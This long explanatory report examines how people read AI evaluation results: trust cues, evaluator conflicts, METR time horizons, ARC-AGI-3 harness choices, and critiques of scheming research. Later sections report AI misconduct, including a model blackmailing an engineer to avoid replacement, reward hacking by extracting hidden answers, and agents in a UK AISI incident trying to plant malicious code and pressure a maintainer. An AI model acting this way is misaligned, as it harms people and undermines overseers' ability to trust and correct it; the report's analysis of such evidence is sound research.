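Readers may also trust a report because of how it looks. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people with and without a background in AI saw three kinds of explanation for an agent's actions. One gave reasons in words, one used words without reasons, and one showed only numbers. The numbers were Q-values, which estimate the future reward each possible action will bring. Participants had no explanation of what the values meant for the decision at hand.

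People with and without a background in AI both had what the researchers call "unwarranted faith in numbers", but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they didn't fully understand them. Those without one thought that an agent must be intelligent if they couldn't understand its numbers.

Any agent of this type can display Q-values, whether it chooses well or badly. The presence of numbers is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and would multiply the odds in the formula by about one. Lai and Tan similarly found that even a stated accuracy of 50% increased trust, although an accuracy figure is at least informative to readers who understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* adds that Ehsan and colleagues showed the numbers in good faith, but that a dishonest designer could show manipulated ones to win trust.

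Length may have a similar effect. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but rated the AI system it described as slightly less trustworthy. Participants may have taken length as a sign of thorough testing, or they may have found something reassuring in the longer card, in which case the higher rating could be reasonable.

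Bogucka and colleagues report that red increases perceived risk, and that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow means higher risk when a design uses both. Two organisations could therefore publish the same finding in different colours and give readers different impressions of the danger.

### A short card compared with a full report

Bogucka and colleagues designed a card that explains an AI system's risks and benefits in plain language. It gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act, then lists benefits, risks and the measures taken against those risks. It also has a place for certifications and shows where to report problems. Twelve people in three focus groups helped design it. They included developers, compliance experts and people with neither background.

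The researchers then tested the card with 235 people from the same three groups, choosing the members of the public to match the US population by age, sex and race. Participants read either the card or a full impact assessment report, and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, as a compliance expert might do for an ethics committee. In all three groups, those given the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Participants also strongly preferred the card, especially members of the public.

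This is better evidence than a preference alone, because participants had to use what they had read. But a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong decision. The card also made the task easier by listing points that belonged in the email. That helps readers if whoever filled in the card chose the points well. The researchers had no product to sell, but a company filling in a card for its own system has a reason to choose mild wording and minor risks.

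An experiment on over-reading could leave a serious risk off the card but keep it in the full report. If people given the card still confidently supported the system, saving time would be a much weaker reason to use the card. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of the source. They would give all participants the same card, changing only the evaluator's name, and ask them before and after reading it how likely they thought the system was to be safe. Half the cards would have to report a failure so that the experiment could also detect people who wrongly dismiss warnings.

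### Describing AI systems in human terms

Critics often warn that anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people, misleads readers about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 US adults who had no background in computer science. Each participant read seven or eight pages of published articles about either language models or recommendation systems.

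The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The anthropomorphic version also tended to present the AI system as acting, while the other presented it as a tool people use. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

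The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, the ratio of how probable the results are if there is an effect to how probable they are if there isn't. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including confidence in safety testing, and was inconclusive on the other.

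A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the change in confidence was about 37, which is strong evidence that their answers changed. The evidence that the articles caused the change is weaker, because the questions changed too.

| Asked before reading | Asked after reading |
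|---|---|
| To what extent can testing an AI system eliminate flaws? | To what extent can testing prevent its use for harmful purposes? |
| To what extent can testing prevent it from being hacked or broken into? | To what extent can testing prevent false statements in its outputs? |
| To what extent can testing prevent people from being harmed by it? | To what extent can testing prevent unexpected outcomes? |

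If people think testing is less able to prevent false statements than to eliminate flaws, their average would fall even if they had read nothing. The questions about losing control of AI seem to have had this problem. Before reading, participants considered statements such as that people may come to rely on AI too much. Afterwards, they considered more extreme ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, by between 0.14 and 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and it fell least among those who had read about the dangers. This was probably because the later statements were harder to agree with, not because the articles about the dangers made people less worried about losing control.

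This weakness doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of wording, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order. It also doesn't affect the result about society, because Hou and colleagues asked that question in the same words both times.

A real drop in confidence wouldn't necessarily mean that readers had misread the articles, either. One article described simulations in which a model threatened to blackmail an executive. That is a reason to worry about AI systems, but it also shows that testing can uncover dangerous behaviour. How confident a reader should be in testing after such an article depends on how confident they were before.

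These results apply only partly to behaviour reports. Participants read general explanations of a technology and answered questions about AI as a whole, so the study doesn't show what they would have concluded about a particular model. Wording can also change a report's content. Writing that a model copied its files because it "wanted" to avoid being shut down, for example, adds a claim about its motive. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content the same when they changed the wording. They also acknowledge that small effects could add up when people encounter such language every day.

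### Evaluators and the companies they assess

Outside evaluators feature prominently in how developers present their safety work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, find blind spots, and foster trust in its own evaluations and safeguards. Outside tests justify that extra trust only if unsafe models are less likely than safe ones to pass them.

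Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small and could come to depend financially on the companies they assess. They compare these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in favour of management. This is a good reason to expect some bias in favour of AI companies, but it doesn't show how large that bias is.

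An evaluator's ties to AI companies can be personal as well as financial. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It takes no other payment from them. METR has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one evaluation were close to company employees.

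Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address this possible conflict. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

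A reader who only counted the conflicts of interest in each organisation's announcement would trust Accenture more than METR, which would reward evaluators for saying less about their ties. Readers need to look for ties that an evaluator hasn't mentioned, and should give it some credit for disclosing others.

Completely separating evaluators from AI companies could also make evaluations worse. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. An expert with friends at the company may still catch more unsafe systems than someone independent who doesn't know where to look.

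Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can issue a pass that is weak evidence of safety if it lacks time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope and disclosed the shortage of time. For the reader, a rushed evaluation has a similar effect to a lenient one, because a rushed evaluator will miss problems and pass more unsafe systems. NPR quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that companies have all the bargaining power, so they can almost dictate the terms.

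Companies may also control what evaluators publish. For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to information including the model's original reasoning text. METR states at the top of the report that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It says this was because the information was sensitive. The note isn't evidence that OpenAI changed any conclusion.

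The effect of such approval on a report's value depends on how a company uses it. If a company blocked every unfavourable report but left the favourable ones alone, a published pass from the strict evaluator would still raise the reader's belief that a system is safe from 80% to 93%, though anyone who knew about an evaluation that never appeared should be suspicious. If the company instead got half of the unfavourable reports reworded to read like passes, 65% of unsafe systems and 97.5% of safe ones would appear to pass, and a pass would raise belief only to about 86%. Control over wording can therefore weaken a published pass more than the power to block reports can, and it is harder for readers to detect.

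### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, no law requires such evaluations.

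OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | A limit on what readers can conclude |
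|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
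| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Four outside organisations now work inside OpenAI, and each studies a different question, so four favourable reports wouldn't confirm the same claim four times. None of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, though someone who reads only that they work there might conclude that they do.

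Apollo's terms help readers somewhat. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a passage merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the findings. A true and important finding could still be left out of the report, but readers would at least have a sign that something was missing.

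Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Their dispute with OpenAI gives readers some reason to discount their view of its motives. Readers can rely less on the researchers' word for the claim about access, since anyone can compare the pledge with the published terms.

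## Case reports: published capability scores and how they were misread

People often see a capability score in a headline, on social media or in a launch announcement, without the report that explains it. Two scores have enough of a public record to show how people interpreted them. They are METR's time horizon and the result of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Neither METR nor ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, sells the models it tests, and both warned against conclusions that some readers drew.

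### How a time horizon works

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long the same work takes people. Fox describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software and research tasks. It then estimates how the model's chance of success varies with that time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%.

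METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S and falls from near 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and log₂(h/t) is the number of times t has to double to reach h. The number b sets how quickly success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half.

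On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. For the curve to give 80% at 27 minutes, its slope b must satisfy b × 3.42 = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so b is about 0.405. One hour is 2.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(−0.405 × 2.27)), or about 0.71, for one-hour tasks. The rest of this table is calculated the same way.

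| Time the task takes a person | Estimated chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Opus 4.5's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Readers are therefore wrong if they conclude from its 50% horizon that it "can do five-hour tasks" or that it can't do eight-hour tasks.

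These percentages are averages over many tasks. A model with a 50% average might succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on half the tasks and never on the others. Retrying a failed task helps only in the first case, and the horizon doesn't show which case applies.

### METR's corrections

The chart of these horizons became famous beyond AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who used the chart to claim that machines would soon match skilled people at most work, safety advocates who took it as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart does not measure any of these things. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told the magazine that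 people were reading too much into the graph.

A month earlier, one of the time horizon paper's main authors had written a note for METR correcting several misunderstandings. A five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for five hours. A model that solves a task usually takes much less time than a person.

People also overstate the precision of the figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks, but the author still saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

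The problem grew with later models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for a model released two months earlier, and it helped create the impression that progress was accelerating. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so it had little evidence of where the model's limit lay. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

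A model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on other work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The METR author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

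A horizon of five hours also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5 would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about 22 seconds or less, but that number is unreliable too, because the curve has only two adjustable values, h and b, and can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model is no worse at short ones.

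The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, which matches the rule of three for a 1% failure rate. The tasks would also need to be almost error-free. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A model that succeeds half the time may save a lot of work where failures do little harm and are easy to spot, so readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating 50% as useless.

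### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and alarmed posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the posts left out that the figure was for 50% success and covered only software tasks. The figure didn't show that Mythos could do most things a person can do in 16 hours.

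Marcus was right about both conditions, but he was too quick to dismiss the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring because the task set would still be hard enough if METR required 80% success. A stricter threshold does give a shorter horizon, with more tasks on either side of it. But to estimate the length of task that Mythos completes half the time, METR needs tasks that Mythos usually fails, and METR had almost run out of those. METR shares Wildeford's worry about the measuring instrument.

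### Benchmark tasks and real work

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

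The full headline of *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) includes the limitation that AI "still fails the judgment test", but neither the headline nor the opening paragraph includes a success rate. Newsroom America incorrectly writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's summary of the original result gave about seven months, though four months fits recent models better. Over two years, doubling every seven months produces about 11-fold growth, compared with 64-fold for doubling every four months.

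Figures from OpenAI suggest that benchmark tasks can differ greatly from a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat these as two points on a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

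Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that the famous charts are far too optimistic. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The METR figures in this comparison are extrapolated from another index of benchmark scores, so the ratios are stronger evidence against such extrapolations than against METR's own measurements. The internal figures also don't cover a fixed set of tasks, because staff choose which ones to give an agent. Even so, the gap is too large for anyone to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast for their own office.

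### The critics and the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark supports no meaningful conclusion. Part of the argument concerns the tasks' realism, or construct validity. A program scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. METR rated how "messy" its tasks were, and no model tested for the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. METR's author accepts that the tasks differ from real work, but considers some of the difference unavoidable in a benchmark.

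The more damaging evidence suggests that the human times are too long to represent people who know the code they are working on. Most tasks between a minute and several hours come from a collection called HCAST, and METR used 97 of them. It had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers who had little experience of the tasks and were recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than recruits of this kind. If the same held for the benchmark, the 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour for someone who knew the code. An employer deciding whether a model can do such a person's work needs that shorter time.

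METR calculated the published confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random selections of tasks, with the human times fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, but they don't cover errors in the human times, which would add further uncertainty.

Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work. The effect of the pay scheme is less clear than Witkin suggests, because METR also paid a bonus to the fastest person on each task, equal to the hourly rate times the average time taken. With three people per task, each had on average a one-in-three chance of winning it. Someone who took 10% longer than average would earn extra hourly pay worth a tenth of the bonus, so taking the extra time was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

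METR's author defends the long-run trend rather than the horizon of any particular model. If every human completion time were five times too long, correcting them would shrink every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. Knowing the code may save people little time on a one-minute task but a lot on a long one, so correcting the times would flatten the trend.

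The human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If they are right for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, with the error growing by the same proportion at each doubling, then the true span is roughly 560, or 9.1 doublings. A doubling time of seven months would become about ten. Progress would be slower but still exponential, which supports METR's claim about the general shape of the trend, at least for tasks like these.

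Claims about recent acceleration are less secure, because they depend on the longest tasks. For most of those tasks, the human completion time is only an estimate, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. The calculation also doesn't account for public solutions. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that Witkin could identify in the benchmark, 11 had solutions online that models could have learned during training.

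The METR author stands by the estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six to seven months over the long run, and by a straight extrapolation that reaches tasks of one working month in 2030. Anyone who expects the trend to accelerate has to guess by how much. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing that one assumption can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

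### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored such attempts.

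| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates ability, because finding the answer is not the same skill as working it out. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones that show where success starts to fall, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

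METR didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still drew a conclusion from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Quoting either "270 hours" or "11.3 hours" as a settled measure of Sol's ability would be a misreading. It would also be wrong to say that METR learned nothing, since the high rate of cheating was itself a finding about the model.

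Some press reports explained the score well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained that a time horizon is not how long a model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. METR had stated its doubts beside the numbers in its summary, which probably made the doubts hard to leave out.

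### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and win. The score compares the number of actions the model uses with a human baseline, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the games.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only whatever notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its reasoning from one action to the next, and the software condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

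| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest scores in their columns. The harness made far more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

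OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated in its second paragraph that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It mentioned the harness only in a footnote, which said that two settings had been changed to match real use better and that the changes didn't target this benchmark. A table further down listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

The comparison with Sol was misleading because Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness and Astra's score did not. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored nearly 13 times as high as Sol in the launch table, but eight times as high when both models used the Standard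 harness. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is also hard to interpret, since a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI had good reasons to use its own harness. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way. For a customer who will use those settings, 99.9% is the more relevant figure.

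ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an "apples-to-apples" comparison and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. But the same harness can handicap models differently if one has learned to rely on stored reasoning and another hasn't. The Standard score measures models under identical conditions, which may not be the conditions in which any of them works best. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

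Human performance is also easy to misread here. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game is solvable by people. A reader might mistake this for a human score of 100% and compare Astra's 62.7% with it. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The claim that Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter harness. It compares Astra with the median among only the people who completed each level.

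### From a score to a claim about intelligence

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The Next Web reports that OpenAI nevertheless declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Saturation is the much narrower claim that a benchmark has become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Astra's score supports that claim only with the Provider Adapter harness.

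The press handled the two scores differently. On launch day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the Standard result first and explained the adapter in the next sentence. The programmer Simon Willison began with 99.9% but gave both figures. The Next Web later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that its next article had described human parity on the same basis.

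The headline of The Next Web's correction makes the opposite mistake and gives the harness too much credit, because the harness can't play without a model. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games when it used the same two features, so much of Astra's success came from the model.

In these examples, informed people misread scores, usually by citing a correct number without its success rate, task type or test conditions. We can't tell from the examples how common such mistakes are, because critics like Marcus choose striking posts to quote and few people write about correct readings. To estimate the frequency, researchers could collect every article published about a score in its first week and count how many state the conditions. They would still have to ask readers what they concluded, because some would supply a missing condition themselves and others would ignore one that was printed.

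### Scores that changed after publication

Readers of OpenAI's announcement could also see different numbers depending on when they read it. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. The rate of false claims listed for Astra on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

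A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. That matches Astra's score at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches its score at high effort. OpenAI says in its notes that it reports the best result from any effort level, which may explain the change. Choosing the best of six results made little difference here because all six were above 96%. It made a large difference with the Standard harness, where the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

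Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more forgiving, and told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing. Readers can't tell from the revisions alone which explanation is right, especially as some of the revisions favoured Anthropic. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would at least let readers judge for themselves.

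## Case reports: published accounts of AI misbehaviour

Unlike a capability score, a behaviour report may not include a number, and readers often have to work out for themselves how often the behaviour happens, under what conditions and from what motive. "Motive" is an awkward word for a machine, but here it means only the result an agent's actions were directed at. A claim about motive therefore predicts which changes to the situation would have stopped those actions.

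### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for its new models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one group of tests, Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. According to the passage Willison quotes, the model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The prompt also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of test runs when the emails described a replacement that shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement didn't.

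A rollout is one run of a model through a scenario. The 84% is therefore the chance of blackmail given this company, these emails and this prompt. The chance in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise:

P(blackmail) = P(similar situation) × P(blackmail in it) + P(any other situation) × P(blackmail in those)

The test estimates only one of these four quantities. If one in a million deployments (an invented figure) resembled the scenario, the first product would be less than one case per million deployments.

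The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure but didn't mention the fictional company or the planted emails. It also kept the word "rollouts", which a reader could easily take to mean product launches. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) left out the test conditions too, but it claimed only an ability, which a test like this can establish. The article itself explained that the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and mentioned that the model had no ethical options.

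Axios wrote that the model acted to avoid being replaced. In one version of the emails, the replacement had the same values as Opus 4. If Opus 4 had been protecting only its values, this should have removed most of its reason for blackmail, but the rate was still 84%. That fits self-preservation, but it also fits a model continuing a story whose details all point towards blackmail. The system card provides some support for the second explanation. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably after training on the published transcripts. Researchers could test this by rewriting the emails so that the company was replacing some other program. If the model blackmailed the engineer just as often, self-preservation wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

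Willison reports in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models in this line of research and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models. The wider testing shows that the behaviour isn't peculiar to one developer's training, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is common outside scenarios of this kind.

### Lessons from ape language research

The best-known critique of such studies is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

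A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Stories like this convinced many people that apes could use language, but nobody had worked out how often apes would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

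Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes that lose details as people retell them. In a well-known story from the GPT-4 system card, the model tried to hire and deceive an online worker. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.

Some reports also lack controls. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model an equally contradictory task about which of two desserts to recommend. If its behaviour is just as inconsistent, the first result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also object to counting ambiguous behaviour as misconduct. In a study of models playing chess against a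 strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept that this is hacking, but the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

They criticise a blackmail study much like the Opus 4 test on similar grounds. Its designers acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result therefore shows that a model can produce blackmail, but little about its tendency to do so unprompted.

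Their last complaint is that words such as "pretending" and "willing" can overstate what an experiment has shown, because a model can play a role convincingly without wanting what the character wants. Hou and colleagues found that anthropomorphic wording hardly changed readers' general opinions of AI, but that finding doesn't address whether the wording is accurate.

The critique is more effective against claims about how common scheming is than as a reason for reassurance. Summerfield and colleagues don't offer it as reassurance, since they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously. Even if the dessert test gave the same result as the shutdown test, the shutdown result could still matter, because confusion over conflicting instructions, though harmless when the subject is dessert, could be dangerous when someone is trying to stop an agent.

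### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes misbehaviour that affected real people. It occurred during a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters against dangerous cyber use. AISI identified 19 actions beyond the scope of the test.

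| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. The maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

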